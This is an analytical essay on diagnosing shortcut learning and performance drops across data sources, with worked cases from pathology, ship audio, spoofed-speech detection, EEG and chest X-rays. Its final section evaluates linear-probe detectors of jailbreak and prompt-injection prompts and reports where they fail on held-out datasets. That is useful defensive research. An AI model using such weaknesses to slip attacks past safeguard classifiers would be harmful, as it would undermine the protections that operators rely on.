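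Embeddings that favour biology do not guarantee good results at new hospitals either. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, concludes that two models captured biology more strongly than stain and scanner. The best models still lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at other institutions.

### Ships that cluster by recording

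*Linear probing enables Ship-Radiated Noise recognition with pretrained audio embeddings* (Hummel, Bhulai and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings from 16 networks to identify types of ship. The networks were pretrained on speech, animal calls and other sounds, and were left unchanged. As in the engineer's example, distances between embeddings depend mainly on the recording, but a linear classifier can still identify the class.

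ShipsEar has eight hours of audio in five classes, one of which is background noise, and the study held out a fifth of its recordings. The second dataset, DeepShip, has more than 45 hours in four classes. Its test recordings were made later than its training recordings, and most of the ships in the test set were absent from training.

Their closest analysis used BEATS, a network pretrained on general audio. In a t-SNE map of the ShipsEar test data, background noise split into three groups, and the test set contained exactly three background recordings. To measure this, Hummel and colleagues ran k-means with one cluster per ship type, then again with one cluster per recording. They also ranked the other test segments by their similarity to each segment and calculated an AUC for finding those with the same label:

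| Measure | ShipsEar, ship type | ShipsEar, recording | DeepShip, ship type | DeepShip, recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMI | 0.22 | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Neighbour AUC | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The two NMI columns for each dataset are not quite comparable, because random clusters score higher when there are more of them. A fifth of ShipsEar is about 580 ten-second segments. If these were split equally among the 21 test recordings, 21 random clusters would have an NMI of about 0.15 with the recordings, while five random clusters would have about 0.01 with the ship types. Chance therefore explains little of ShipsEar's 0.66 for recordings. DeepShip has 237 test recordings. If they were the same length as ShipsEar's, random clusters would score about 0.4, so chance would explain much more of DeepShip's 0.62.

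The AUC does not have this problem, and it gives the same ranking. But it inflates the score for ship type, because segments from one recording always share a type. With about four ShipsEar recordings per type, embeddings that separated recordings perfectly but contained no other information about type would still score about 0.62. That would account for over half of the gap between 0.72 and chance.

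### What a linear probe could still read

A linear probe that Hummel and colleagues trained on the BEATS embeddings identified ship types with 74.0% accuracy on ShipsEar and 65.4% on DeepShip. A logistic regression on simple spectrograms scored 48.6% and 56.4%. The ShipsEar figure is based on 21 recordings. If the probe got each recording entirely right or entirely wrong, the standard error would be about 10 percentage points.

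The way the types clustered was a poor guide to the probe's accuracy. These are the ShipsEar results for three networks and the spectrogram baseline:

| Embedding | NMI with ship type | Neighbour AUC | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2.0 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 78.0% |
| BEATS | 0.22 | 0.72 | 74.0% |
| AvesEcho | 0.39 | 0.71 | 64.3% |
| Spectrogram | 0.16 | 0.71 | 48.6% |

Wav2Vec2.0, a speech network, scored lowest on both geometric measures but had the most accurate probe. A developer who chose a network by its clusters would have picked AvesEcho and lost 14 points of accuracy.

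Hummel and colleagues then checked in several ways whether the BEATS probe had relied on recording identity. In one test, they shuffled the ship types between recordings and retrained the probe. Accuracy fell to 44.6% on ShipsEar and 22.9% on DeepShip, and they concluded that the original probe used real differences between ship types.

The control is weaker evidence for this than it seems. In the version by Chaibub Neto and colleagues, the split is random, so a model can recognise a recording from training and predict its false label. Here the ShipsEar test recordings were absent from training, so recognising recordings could not help with true or false labels. With false labels, accuracy would have fallen to chance whatever the embeddings contained. The grouped split is better evidence that the 74% did not come from memorised recordings.

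The shuffle does provide a realistic chance level. On ShipsEar it was 44.6%, well above the 20% expected from guessing among five equally common classes, so the probe's advantage may be nearer 29 points than 54. With so few recordings, the result of one shuffle can be far from the average, so a developer should repeat it many times. Neither the split nor the shuffle can rule out features that accompany a ship type but don't come from the ship. For example, if ferries always passed the microphone at the same distance, the probe could learn the distance. On ShipsEar, other recordings of the same ship could also have been in the training data.

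Hummel and colleagues also clustered the probe's outputs, one number per class, instead of the embeddings. The NMI with ship type rose from 0.22 to 0.42 on ShipsEar and from 0.13 to 0.36 on DeepShip. They take this as a sign that the probe isolates ship type and suppresses recording-specific effects. It is almost guaranteed to isolate ship type, since they trained it to give different outputs for different types. Showing that it suppresses recording-specific effects would require measuring how well the outputs match individual recordings within a ship type, which they do not report.

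The clusters might have become cleaner simply because there were fewer dimensions. To test this, they reduced the embeddings with PCA instead, and the NMI rose only to 0.27 and 0.14. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that any reduction in dimensions would have the same effect. But PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance, and differences between recordings probably account for much of that variance. The outputs of a probe trained on shuffled labels would be a fairer comparison, because they have the same number of dimensions and come from the same kind of training.

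The last check tested how the probe uses individual features. Hummel and colleagues set each number in the embedding to zero in turn and reran the probe. They argue that the probe relies on a small part of the embedding, because most removals made no difference and a few caused a large drop in accuracy. Features that duplicate one another could give the same result, since removing one leaves the others in place. The check also doesn't show whether the important features carry information about the ship, the recording or both.

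### Information that a classifier ignores

The embeddings may still have contained the recording information even though the probe succeeded, because a linear classifier can leave a strong signal unused. Its score is s = w·z + b, where z is the embedding, w the weights and b a constant. If an embedding moves a distance t along a direction u, the score changes by t(w·u). When w·u is zero, the score stays the same, however much the embeddings vary in that direction.

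Suppose the engineer's training data had only good bearings on Monday and only worn bearings on Tuesday. Two classifiers could both get every training segment right:

- Rule A answers "worn" when rattle − 1 is positive.
- Rule B answers "worn" when (rattle − 1) + 0.3 × (ventilation − 5.5) is positive.

Rules A and B use the same embeddings, so a source classifier would identify the day perfectly in either case, and its score can't distinguish the rules. On the eight segments, where each day has both classes, A gets all eight right and B gets four.

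A nearest-neighbour classifier is an exception, because it predicts directly from distances in the latent space. de Jong and colleagues looked at the neighbours that had voted for a wrong cancer type, using two types that all five centres had supplied. If the centre had no influence, a fifth of these neighbours would come from the same centre as the misclassified image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did, which is evidence that hospital signatures contributed to the errors, at least for this kind of classifier.

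Whether other classifiers pick up a source signal depends on their training data. Grisi and colleagues trained linear probes on data in which the link between centre and class grew from none to complete. Models with higher margins lost less of their above-chance accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.93 on familiar centres and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones, where the probes were also tested on unfamiliar images. The older index predicted the loss about as well on familiar centres. These measures therefore estimate how easily a future classifier could learn a shortcut, but they can't show that an existing one has.

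### Remove the source and see what changes

To test an existing classifier, the developer can remove the directions that separate the sources and run the classifier again without retraining it. The steps are:

1. Within each class, calculate the average embedding of each source. The differences between these averages give the source directions, at most one fewer than the number of sources for each class.
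2. Find perpendicular directions of length 1 that span them, and make these the columns of a matrix U.
3. Replace each embedding z with z − UUᵀ(z − z̄), where z̄ is the overall average. This gives every example the same value along the source directions.
4. Compare the classifier's accuracy before and after, on data where source and class are not linked.
5. Repeat the test with random directions.

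In the engineer's example, this removes the ventilation axis. Rule A still gets all eight segments right, while Rule B improves from four to eight, so B was using the day. The test would not have revealed this on the original training data, where B would score 100% before and after because the rattle alone also gives the right answers.

Calculating the averages within a class also matters. In the training data, Monday's average is (0.5, 0) and Tuesday's is (10.5, 2), so the direction between them includes the rattle. Removing that direction would also remove some of the class signal. If every source has only one class, as in the original workshop with two machines, the developer cannot separate the source direction from the class direction.

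The random comparison checks whether any removal of this size would do similar damage. Simply drawing the same number of directions is too lenient. In an embedding of 768 numbers, 20 random directions contain on average 2.6% of the variance, while 20 source directions may contain most of it. The random directions should therefore match both the number and the variance removed as closely as possible. The results suggest different explanations:

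| Source directions removed | Matched random directions removed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new sources rises | Little change | Source features were misleading the classifier |
| Accuracy falls | Little change | The classifier used these directions, for the source, the class or both |
| Little change | Little change | The classifier does not depend on these directions |
| Accuracy falls | Similar fall | The damage is not specific to the source |

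Little change after altering the embeddings is weak evidence that a classifier does not use source information. That information may remain in other directions or in combinations of features that a linear method misses. The developer should train a new, nonlinear classifier on the altered embeddings to test whether it can still predict the source. Kömen and colleagues had a related difficulty when correcting for hospital signatures. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, standardising the stain colours and correcting the embeddings for the centre did not eliminate the drops in performance.

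A fall in accuracy can also mislead, because the altered embeddings may be unlike any the classifier was trained on. Retraining the classifier on the altered embeddings avoids that problem, but instead tests whether a classifier could work without the source directions. Even a clear result does not identify the physical cue. The direction from Monday to Tuesday could equally represent ventilation noise or a microphone that someone moved overnight.

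## Change the suspected cue, then divide the drop among its causes

To test a specific physical cue, such as the ventilation noise, the engineer has to change it in the recordings themselves and check whether the predictions also change.

### Remove the cue, move it or balance it

Suppose the engineer suspects that the program recognises the hum of machine B. There are three ways to test this:

- **Remove it.** Filter the hum out of the test recordings. A program that relies on the hum will miss worn bearings.
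- **Move it to the other class.** Mix the hum into recordings of good bearings. A program that follows the hum will call them worn.
- **Balance it.** Collect or select data in which the hum is equally common in both classes, then retrain and test again.

Moving a cue usually gives clearer evidence than removing it. A filter that removes the hum may also damage the rattle, and accuracy would then fall whichever sound the program used. If the program relies on the hum, adding it to a recording of a good bearing should produce one particular error, a label of "worn". The engineer should also add an equally loud sound at another frequency, to check whether any added sound has the same effect.

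Removing a cue can also miss a shortcut. If the program answers "worn" when it detects either the hum or the rattle, it still classifies a rattling worn bearing correctly after the hum is removed. Adding the hum to a good bearing exposes the shortcut, because the program then wrongly answers "worn".

As with altered embeddings, retraining on altered recordings shows how well a program can do without the cue, not what the existing program does.

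### What a saliency map leaves open

A saliency map scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used a method called expected gradients. For pixel i of an image x, it averages

(x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

over many reference images x′ and over points on the straight line from x′ to x, where f is the network's output. Their maps of chest X-rays sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The style of these markers differed between the sources of the COVID-19 images and the others.

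The map doesn't show how a different marker would change the network's output, so DeGrave and colleagues swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 in the positive image and rose by 13.85 in the negative one, and the latter change multiplies the odds by about a million. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, none matched the first change and about four matched the second. These figures come from one pair of images, so they show how much a marker can change the output but not how often markers determine the prediction.

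Some cues have no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that the contrast and sharpness of a whole X-ray can act as shortcuts. A map that highlights the lungs can't show whether the network used signs of disease in the lungs or their contrast.

Maps can also suggest a cause without testing it. In *Quantifying Domain Shift in 3D-CNNs for Heart-Sound-Based Pulmonary Hypertension Detection*, Giordano, Costa and colleagues report an AUC of 0.89 on one dataset and 0.48 on another. Their maps focused on the relevant heart sound in the first dataset but not in the second, and they conclude that the network relied on shortcuts in the second. That is a reasonable suspicion, but a network that had learned nothing useful might produce similar maps. Altering the sound outside the highlighted region would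 help distinguish the two explanations.

### Silence in fake speech

Research on fake speech has the most complete series of such tests. Much of it uses data from ASVspoof, a public challenge to distinguish genuine recordings from computer-generated or converted speech. The usual score is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where the fraction of genuine clips rejected equals the fraction of fake clips accepted. A perfect detector has an EER of 0%, and guessing gives 50%. Above 50%, the detector tends to rate fake clips as more genuine than real ones.

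Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, noticed that genuine clips in the 2019 data tended to have longer silences at the beginning and end. Speech generators usually produce no such silence. A small network that received only one number, the length of the opening silence, had an EER of 15.1% on the evaluation data. The team then trained full detectors with and without the silence:

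| Detector | EER with silence | EER with silence trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 | 3.6% | 15.5% |
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% |
| CNN | 7.5% | 26.3% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% |

They also trained an LSTM on untouched audio and trimmed the silence from only the evaluation clips. The LSTM's EER rose from 7.4% to 35.3%, so it depended heavily on that silence.

Trimming removes the content of the silence as well as its length. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that a silence may contain microphone noise that a speech generator can't imitate, which would be a legitimate clue. The one-number network avoids this ambiguity because its only input was the length.

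Holding out sources would not have exposed this cue. The evaluation data contain 13 methods of making fake speech, nearly all of them absent from training, but the silence rule still worked because many of the new methods also left out the silence. The cue hid how poorly the detector performed on new methods. Without silence, the CNN had an EER of 0.7% on the development data, which contain the same six methods as the training data, and 26.3% on the evaluation data.

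Voice is another candidate besides silence. *Speaker-Invariant Representation Learning for Spoofing Detection via Gradient Reversal* (2026) argues that detectors can learn a speech generator's characteristic voice and treat it as a sign that the speech is fake.

### Plant a cue and reverse it

In *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures* (2023), Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues generalized this kind of test. They altered every clip of one class in the training data, then altered either the same class or the other class in the test data. The table gives EERs for two detectors trained with every fake altered, a GMM (a classical statistical model) and an LCNN (a neural network). Without alterations, the EER was 7.9% for the GMM and 1.4% for the LCNN.

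| Alteration | GMM, fakes altered in test | GMM, genuine altered in test | LCNN, fakes altered in test | LCNN, genuine altered in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 0.0% | 97.9% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| White noise | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Coarser amplitude steps (µ-law) | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.3% | 42.0% |
| Non-speech set to zero | 0.6% | 90.5% | 0.4% | 35.7% |
| Changed loudness | 7.8% | 9.0% | 0.7% | 23.9% |

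With MP3 compression or noise, the same detector is perfect when the cue keeps its meaning and almost perfectly wrong when the cue reverses.

Shim and colleagues also fitted a regression to the detectors' scores. In their model, the average scores of the two classes differ by d + 2β when the cue keeps its meaning and by d − 2β when it reverses, where d comes from the class and β from the cue. For the GMM with MP3 compression, d is 0.29 and β is 0.51, so the difference is 1.31 standard deviations when the cue keeps its meaning and −0.74 when it reverses.

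These results show that a detector can learn such a cue when the cue marks every example of a class, but not that the original data contain one. The experiments also don't test the detector on data where the cue is absent or equally common in both classes, a case that matters for new sources. A developer who plants a cue should include that case and also try cues that are less strongly linked to the class.

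### Shortcut or change of channel?

A detector may also fail on altered audio for a legitimate reason. A telephone codec, for example, compresses speech and can blur the traces that synthesis leaves. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, try to separate this from reliance on a shortcut. Their model of a recording has three ingredients:

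- Z, the traces that the synthesis itself leaves
- C_d, the habits of a particular production process, such as trimming silence
- C_i, effects unrelated to the class, such as a codec

They diagnose a shortcut when C_d is associated with the label in the training data and the model's embedding still depends on C_d when Z is fixed. A loss of accuracy caused by a change in C_i is domain shift.

To check the first condition, they compared genuine and fake clips on 11 acoustic measurements. Measurements of non-speech separated the two well in the 2019 data, less well in the 2021 data and hardly at all in the evaluation data of ASVspoof 5, whose organisers had trimmed the non-speech. To check the second, they added four seconds of silence or noise to clips and measured the detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error at a fixed threshold.

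Four seconds of opening silence raised one network's cost by more than 60 times its original value. Because that value was only 0.004, absolute costs are easier to compare. The networks read only about four seconds of audio, so silence at the start might have pushed out the speech. This table therefore uses the results for silence at the end of a clip, converted to absolute costs.

| Training | Unaltered | Silence added to fakes | Silence added to all clips |
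|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 2019 data | 0.004 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Standard, 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| With random trimming, 2019 data | 0.203 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| With random trimming, both datasets | 0.261 | 0.20 | 0.52 |

The first row is good evidence of a shortcut. Performance drops by the same amount whether silence is added only to the fakes or to the genuine clips as well, so almost all the new errors are fakes classified as genuine. We would expect this error from a network that associates silence with genuine speech.

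In the last row, adding silence to every clip raised the cost of the network trained with random trimming by 0.26, more than the 0.18 in the first row. This contradicts Rubio and colleagues' conclusion that training with random trimming fully freed the networks from the cue. The fixed threshold may explain part of the rise, since shifting all the scores equally produces errors even if their ranking stays the same.

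The relative measure also exaggerates the contrast between datasets. For altering the opening silence on the fakes, the first network's relative increase in cost fell from 64 on the 2019 data to 0.6 on the 2021 data. But the network's cost on unaltered 2021 clips was already 0.302, so the absolute increase fell only from about 0.25 to 0.17.

For comparison, the team looked at codecs and found that GSM, a mobile-phone codec, raised the cost by 81% for the standard network and 68% for the one with random trimming, both trained on the 2019 data. Rubio and colleagues treat similar losses across models as a sign of domain shift, and a loss confined to some models as a sign of a shortcut. This is a useful first check, but models that share a shortcut would also fail together. The direction of the errors is more convincing evidence.

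### Words and phonemes in brain signals

A developer can sometimes balance a cue without editing any examples, by keeping only those in which the cue is constant. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, did this with recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In one of their datasets, KaraOne, 14 people imagined saying seven phonemes (single speech sounds or short syllables) and four words.

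A classifier could tell words from phonemes with 84% accuracy. A classifier can therefore beat chance on any task whose classes contain different shares of words, even without information about the sounds themselves. In one test of imagined speech, accuracy was 0.0288 above chance (p = 0.0011). When Adeika and Osuagwu kept only the phonemes, accuracy fell to 0.0015 below chance, and no participant scored above the individual significance threshold.

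A second case shows that testing on new prompts does not rule out a misleading cue. The classifier had to detect prompts containing the vowel "iy", and its accuracy was 58.8% on prompts absent from training. But all four prompts with the vowel were phonemes, compared with three of the seven without it, so the classifier could still rely on prompt type. With phonemes only, accuracy was 51.2%.

Dropping the words also removes training data, which could weaken a real effect, so this test too needs a control with the same number of training examples. It is somewhat reassuring that, in the same dataset, restricting the prompts reduced an effect in the two seconds before imagining began by only about half.

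Adeika and Osuagwu also tested a classifier on parts of the recording that contained the cue but not the class. The classifier distinguished imagining from resting with 61% accuracy. Imagining always came after a prompt, so they applied the classifier to the interval between the prompt and the start of imagining. It labelled 66% of those intervals as imagining, compared with 61% of the real imagining periods and 39% of the rest periods, so it had learned a change that follows the prompt.

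### X-rays from several hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai, where 34% showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. AUC was 0.931 on new images from these two hospitals together and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Sorting the two-hospital images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

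Much of the network's 0.931 AUC came from comparing sick patients at one hospital with healthy patients at the other. Its AUC was 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so it ranked patients in Indiana at least as well as those at either training hospital. Most of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 came from losing the easy comparisons between hospitals.

Zech and colleagues then balanced the cue by training on data in which 5% of patients at both Mount Sinai and NIH had pneumonia. AUC was 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH, AUC was 0.860 internally and 0.650 in Indiana. The imbalance seems to have inflated the internal score and also made the network itself worse, although Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia and the intervals around its scores are wide.

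The COVID-19 networks had a more extreme version of this problem, because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another. DeGrave and colleagues report that their networks lost half of their predictive performance on data from new hospitals. They also warn that the external score may still be too high, because some cues, such as the patient's position, carried over to the new data.

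*Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that networks could still use traces of the images' source after the researchers had cropped the images to the lungs and removed several known confounders. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a systematic review in which Roberts and colleagues judged the COVID-19 imaging models unfit for clinical use because of flaws and biases.

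### Harder data or different data?

Intervening on a cue shows that a model uses it, but the cue may account for only part of the drop. Müller, Evans and colleagues (2024), in *Harder or Different?*, divide a drop by training a second model on the new data. Let E(D→D′) be the error rate of a model trained on dataset D and tested on dataset D′. Then

E(D→D′) − E(D→D) = [E(D′→D′) − E(D→D)] + [E(D→D′) − E(D′→D′)].

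The first bracket is the hardness gap, the extra error that remains even for a model trained on the new data. The second is the difference gap, the extra error from training on the old data instead.

The team trained detectors of fake speech on the 2019 ASVspoof data, after trimming the silence at both ends. These are the increases in EER, in percentage points, for two of their four detectors:

| New data | Detector | Total | Harder | Different |
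|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, cut to 0.25 seconds | RawNet2 | 33.4 | 30.4 | 3.0 |
| | SSL W2V2 | 23.1 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| Telephone and internet calls (2021) | RawNet2 | 15.3 | −0.6 | 15.9 |
| | SSL W2V2 | 11.8 | 0.6 | 11.2 |
| Fakes from other collections (2021) | RawNet2 | 18.1 | −2.2 | 20.3 |
| | SSL W2V2 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 14.0 |
| In-the-Wild, celebrity recordings | RawNet2 | 40.6 | −6.4 | 47.0 |
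| | SSL W2V2 | 30.3 | 0.1 | 30.2 |

Cutting the clips makes the task harder, as expected. For the new collections, almost all of the increase in error comes from the data being different rather than harder. RawNet2 even did better on the celebrity recordings than on the original data once it was trained on them. A larger model of the same kind may therefore not help much.

The data split probably understates hardness. Müller and colleagues split each dataset 80/20 into training and test sets, discarded the official split of the 2019 data by method, and describe no grouping by speaker. If a celebrity's voice or a recording's background appears in both the training and test sets, E(D′→D′) will be too low, making hardness look too small and difference too large. A fair version needs a grouped split in both datasets.

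A large difference gap also does not prove that the model used a shortcut. The calls contain the same fakes as the 2019 data, and a codec may have distorted a legitimate clue in a way that a retrained model can handle. Deciding between these explanations requires an intervention.

In image recognition, by contrast, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) attribute the drop to slightly harder images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, they built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3% to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and by 11% to 14% on the new ImageNet set. For CIFAR-10.2, another re-creation of CIFAR-10, Müller and colleagues cite a drop of about 15 points, 10 from hardness and 5 from difference.

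### When there is too little data for a second model

The method in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* needs labelled examples from the new source, but not enough to train another model. It compares the two sources on the kinds of example that are common in both. If p(x) and q(x) are the densities of examples in the old and new data, the shared distribution is proportional to

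p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)).

The weights come from a classifier trained to tell old data from new, using equal amounts of each. If c(x) is its estimated probability that example x is new, each old example gets weight c(x) and each new example gets weight 1 − c(x). Examples whose source is easy to identify therefore count for little, which leaves mostly examples of the kind both sources share. The accuracy drop then splits into three parts: the change from the old data to the shared examples, the change from old to new labels on those examples, and the change from the shared examples to the new data.

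In the paper's example, a model that predicts employment is right for 70% of people in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. If most of the drop falls in the middle step, similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, and the developer needs new labels or new inputs. If most of it falls in the last step, Maryland has kinds of people who were rare in the training data, and collecting data on more of them should help.

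The method fails when a classifier can identify the source almost perfectly, because hardly any shared examples remain. In Zech and colleagues' study, a network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. The developer can instead compare the sources on a few chosen features or on part of an embedding, but the result then depends on that choice.

Two later papers extend the idea. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) breaks the drop down in more detail, but leaves AUC and direct analysis of images and text to future work. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) searches for subgroups in which performance fell sharply, because an average can hide these declines.

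### Class proportions, thresholds and labels

Three other causes of a drop have nothing to do with what the model learned about its sources, and the checks are cheap.

**Class proportions.** If a fraction π of the examples is positive, accuracy is

π · (accuracy on positives) + (1 − π) · (accuracy on negatives).

The developer can put the new π into this formula and keep the old accuracy for each class. Any change in the result then comes only from the class proportions.

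Precision depends even more on class proportions. In the pneumonia study, 49% of the images that the jointly trained network flagged at Mount Sinai showed pneumonia, compared with 1.3% in Indiana. With Mount Sinai's error rates and Indiana's 1% prevalence, precision would have been about 1.8%, so nearly all of the drop comes from pneumonia being rarer in Indiana.

A misplaced threshold can cause part of the drop. The model may still rank new examples well, so AUC within the new source stays high while accuracy falls. To measure the effect, the developer chooses a new threshold on some of the new recordings and scores the model on the others.

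A change in class proportions can itself misplace the threshold. If the examples within each class are unchanged and the model's probabilities were accurate, the corrected log odds are

old log odds + log(π′/(1 − π′)) − log(π/(1 − π)),

where π′ is the new fraction of positives. When worn bearings go from 50% to 20% of the data, the correction divides the odds by four. A segment that the program calls worn with a probability of 0.8 then has a true probability of 0.5, so the threshold should move from 0.5 to 0.8.

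**Label definitions.** Two sources may define the same label differently. At Mount Sinai, the labelling program marked an image positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals. Relabelling a sample from each source under one rule and scoring the model again tests for this.

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether a difference in labelling explained the performance gap between two COVID-19 datasets. Many of the positive images in one dataset came from publications, which tend to show visible disease, whereas the other dataset's positive labels came from laboratory tests. They relabelled the second dataset so that only images with signs a radiologist had noted were positive, and the gap persisted. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* applies the same idea to the test data, including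 a version in which every type of pneumonia is labelled positive.

### Divide a drop of 37 points

Suppose the engineer's program scores 99% under a random split and 62% in a new workshop. In the familiar workshops, half of the bearings are worn. When whole recordings from those workshops are held out, the program correctly classifies 98% of worn bearings and 94% of good ones. In the new workshop, 20% of the bearings are worn by the engineer's definition, but the staff call a bearing worn at an earlier stage of damage.

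The engineer moves from the first score to the last, changing one thing at a time:

| Test | Accuracy | Drop in points | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar workshops, random split | 99.0% | | |
| Whole recordings held out | 96.0% | 3.0 | Leakage |
| Same results, reweighted to 20% worn | 94.8% | 1.2 | Class proportions |
| New workshop, program trained there | 90.0% | 4.8 | Harder data |
| New workshop, original training data without the hum, new threshold | 85.0% | 5.0 | Other differences |
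| New workshop, original program, new threshold | 78.0% | 7.0 | Reliance on the hum |
| New workshop, original program and threshold | 66.0% | 12.0 | Misplaced threshold |
| Same predictions, the staff's labels | 62.0% | 4.0 | Label definitions |

The fourth row needs a grouped split within the new workshop and about as much training data as the original program had. With less data, the new program would do worse, making the new workshop look harder than it is.

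A new threshold alone would recover the largest item, 12 points, and an agreed definition would recover another 4. More recordings from other workshops might recover some of a further 12 points due to the hum and other differences. Recovering the 4.8 points due to hardness may require a better microphone.

The number of points assigned to each cause depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the engineer removes the hum before changing the threshold, and accuracy rises from 66% to 80%. The new threshold then adds only 5 points, bringing accuracy to 85%. In this order, the hum accounts for 14 points instead of 7, because it had also pushed scores across the old threshold. The two causes together account for 19 points in either order. The engineer can report both orders or average them, which gives 10.5 points to the hum and 8.5 to the threshold.

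Each row also has sampling error. With eight recordings in the new workshop, a difference of 4 or 5 points could easily be due to chance. The engineer should resample whole recordings and repeat the calculation to see which causes have effects larger than the sampling error.

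## The whole procedure applied to detectors of malicious prompts

Developers often put a detector in front of a language model to catch malicious prompts, which request harmful material or are written to make the model act against its instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 public datasets to train such detectors and test them on whole datasets left out of training. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The study covers most steps of the diagnosis, and readers can use its tables to carry out some of the others.

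Each detector is a linear probe on the activations of an unchanged language model. Activations are the numbers a layer of the network computes for a piece of text, and here they serve as the prompt's embedding. The main experiment uses Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. A logistic regression takes 4,096 activations from the model's last layer and outputs the probability that the prompt is malicious.

### Predicting the class from the dataset

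The benchmark has 105,034 prompts, of which 47% are malicious. For the held-out tests, Fomin merged the smallest dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 datasets. Six contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both.

Fomin does not report a source-only baseline, but we can calculate from the class counts that its accuracy would be 90%, compared with 53% for always answering "benign". Ranking prompts by the share of malicious prompts in their dataset would give an AUC of 0.974. AUC compares pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt, and only 2% of these pairs come from the same dataset. A detector can therefore have a very high AUC here while ranking prompts badly within each dataset.

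Some source features are easy to find. Every prompt in Mosscap, a dataset of only malicious prompts, begins with the same instruction, so a probe could learn to treat that instruction as a sign of malice.

Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset, all of them in the wholly benign datasets. When one benign dataset is the test set, copies of its prompts in the others stay in training. Holding out datasets therefore doesn't eliminate this leakage, although Fomin writes that it does. Removing the copies would probably lower the held-out scores and widen the gap, as Fomin also expects.

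### AUC on familiar and new datasets

Under random five-fold cross-validation, the Llama probe had an AUC of 0.996. On the official test splits that six of the datasets provide, it had 0.997, but those prompts also come from familiar sources. When Fomin held out one dataset at a time, AUC fell to 0.912, below the 0.974 that the dataset's name alone would give. The pattern was similar for three other language models:

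| Language model | Random split | Datasets held out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

A smaller training set can't explain the gap, because each random fold removes a fifth of the prompts, while holding out BIPIA, the largest dataset, removes only 14%. But holding out a dataset can remove most examples of one kind of malicious prompt. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain direct requests for harmful material. Accuracy on the two together was 71% when Fomin held them out one at a time and 45% when both were missing from training. The 0.912 is therefore a better estimate of performance on a new dataset that resembles some of the old ones than on a new kind of attack.

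Fomin chose the layer for the other three models by its held-out accuracy, so those models' held-out scores are probably a little too high. The choice can matter, since average accuracy on Llama ranged from 71.6% to 82.3% across seven combinations of layer and position in the text.

### Accuracy from 43% to almost 100%

These are the Llama probe's accuracies on each dataset when that dataset was absent from training:

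| Dataset | Prompts | Malicious | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 100% | 42.8% |
| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 100% | 55.8% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 100% | 71.4% |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 100% | 79.4% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 100% | 90.8% |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 100% | 98.9% |
| BIPIA | 15,000 | 95% | 63.1% |
| Jayavibhav | 10,000 | 50% | 69.1% |
| Deepset | 546 | 37% | 77.7% |
| Qualifire | 5,000 | 40% | 77.8% |
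| WildJailbreak | 2,210 | 91% | 78.6% |
| SafeGuard | 8,236 | 30% | 96.7% |
| Enron | 10,000 | 0% | 82.6% |
| 10k Prompts | 9,924 | 0% | 92.4% |
| SoftAge | 1,001 | 0% | 95.1% |
| OpenOrca | 9,997 | 0% | 98.0% |
| Dolly | 10,000 | 0% | 99.6% |

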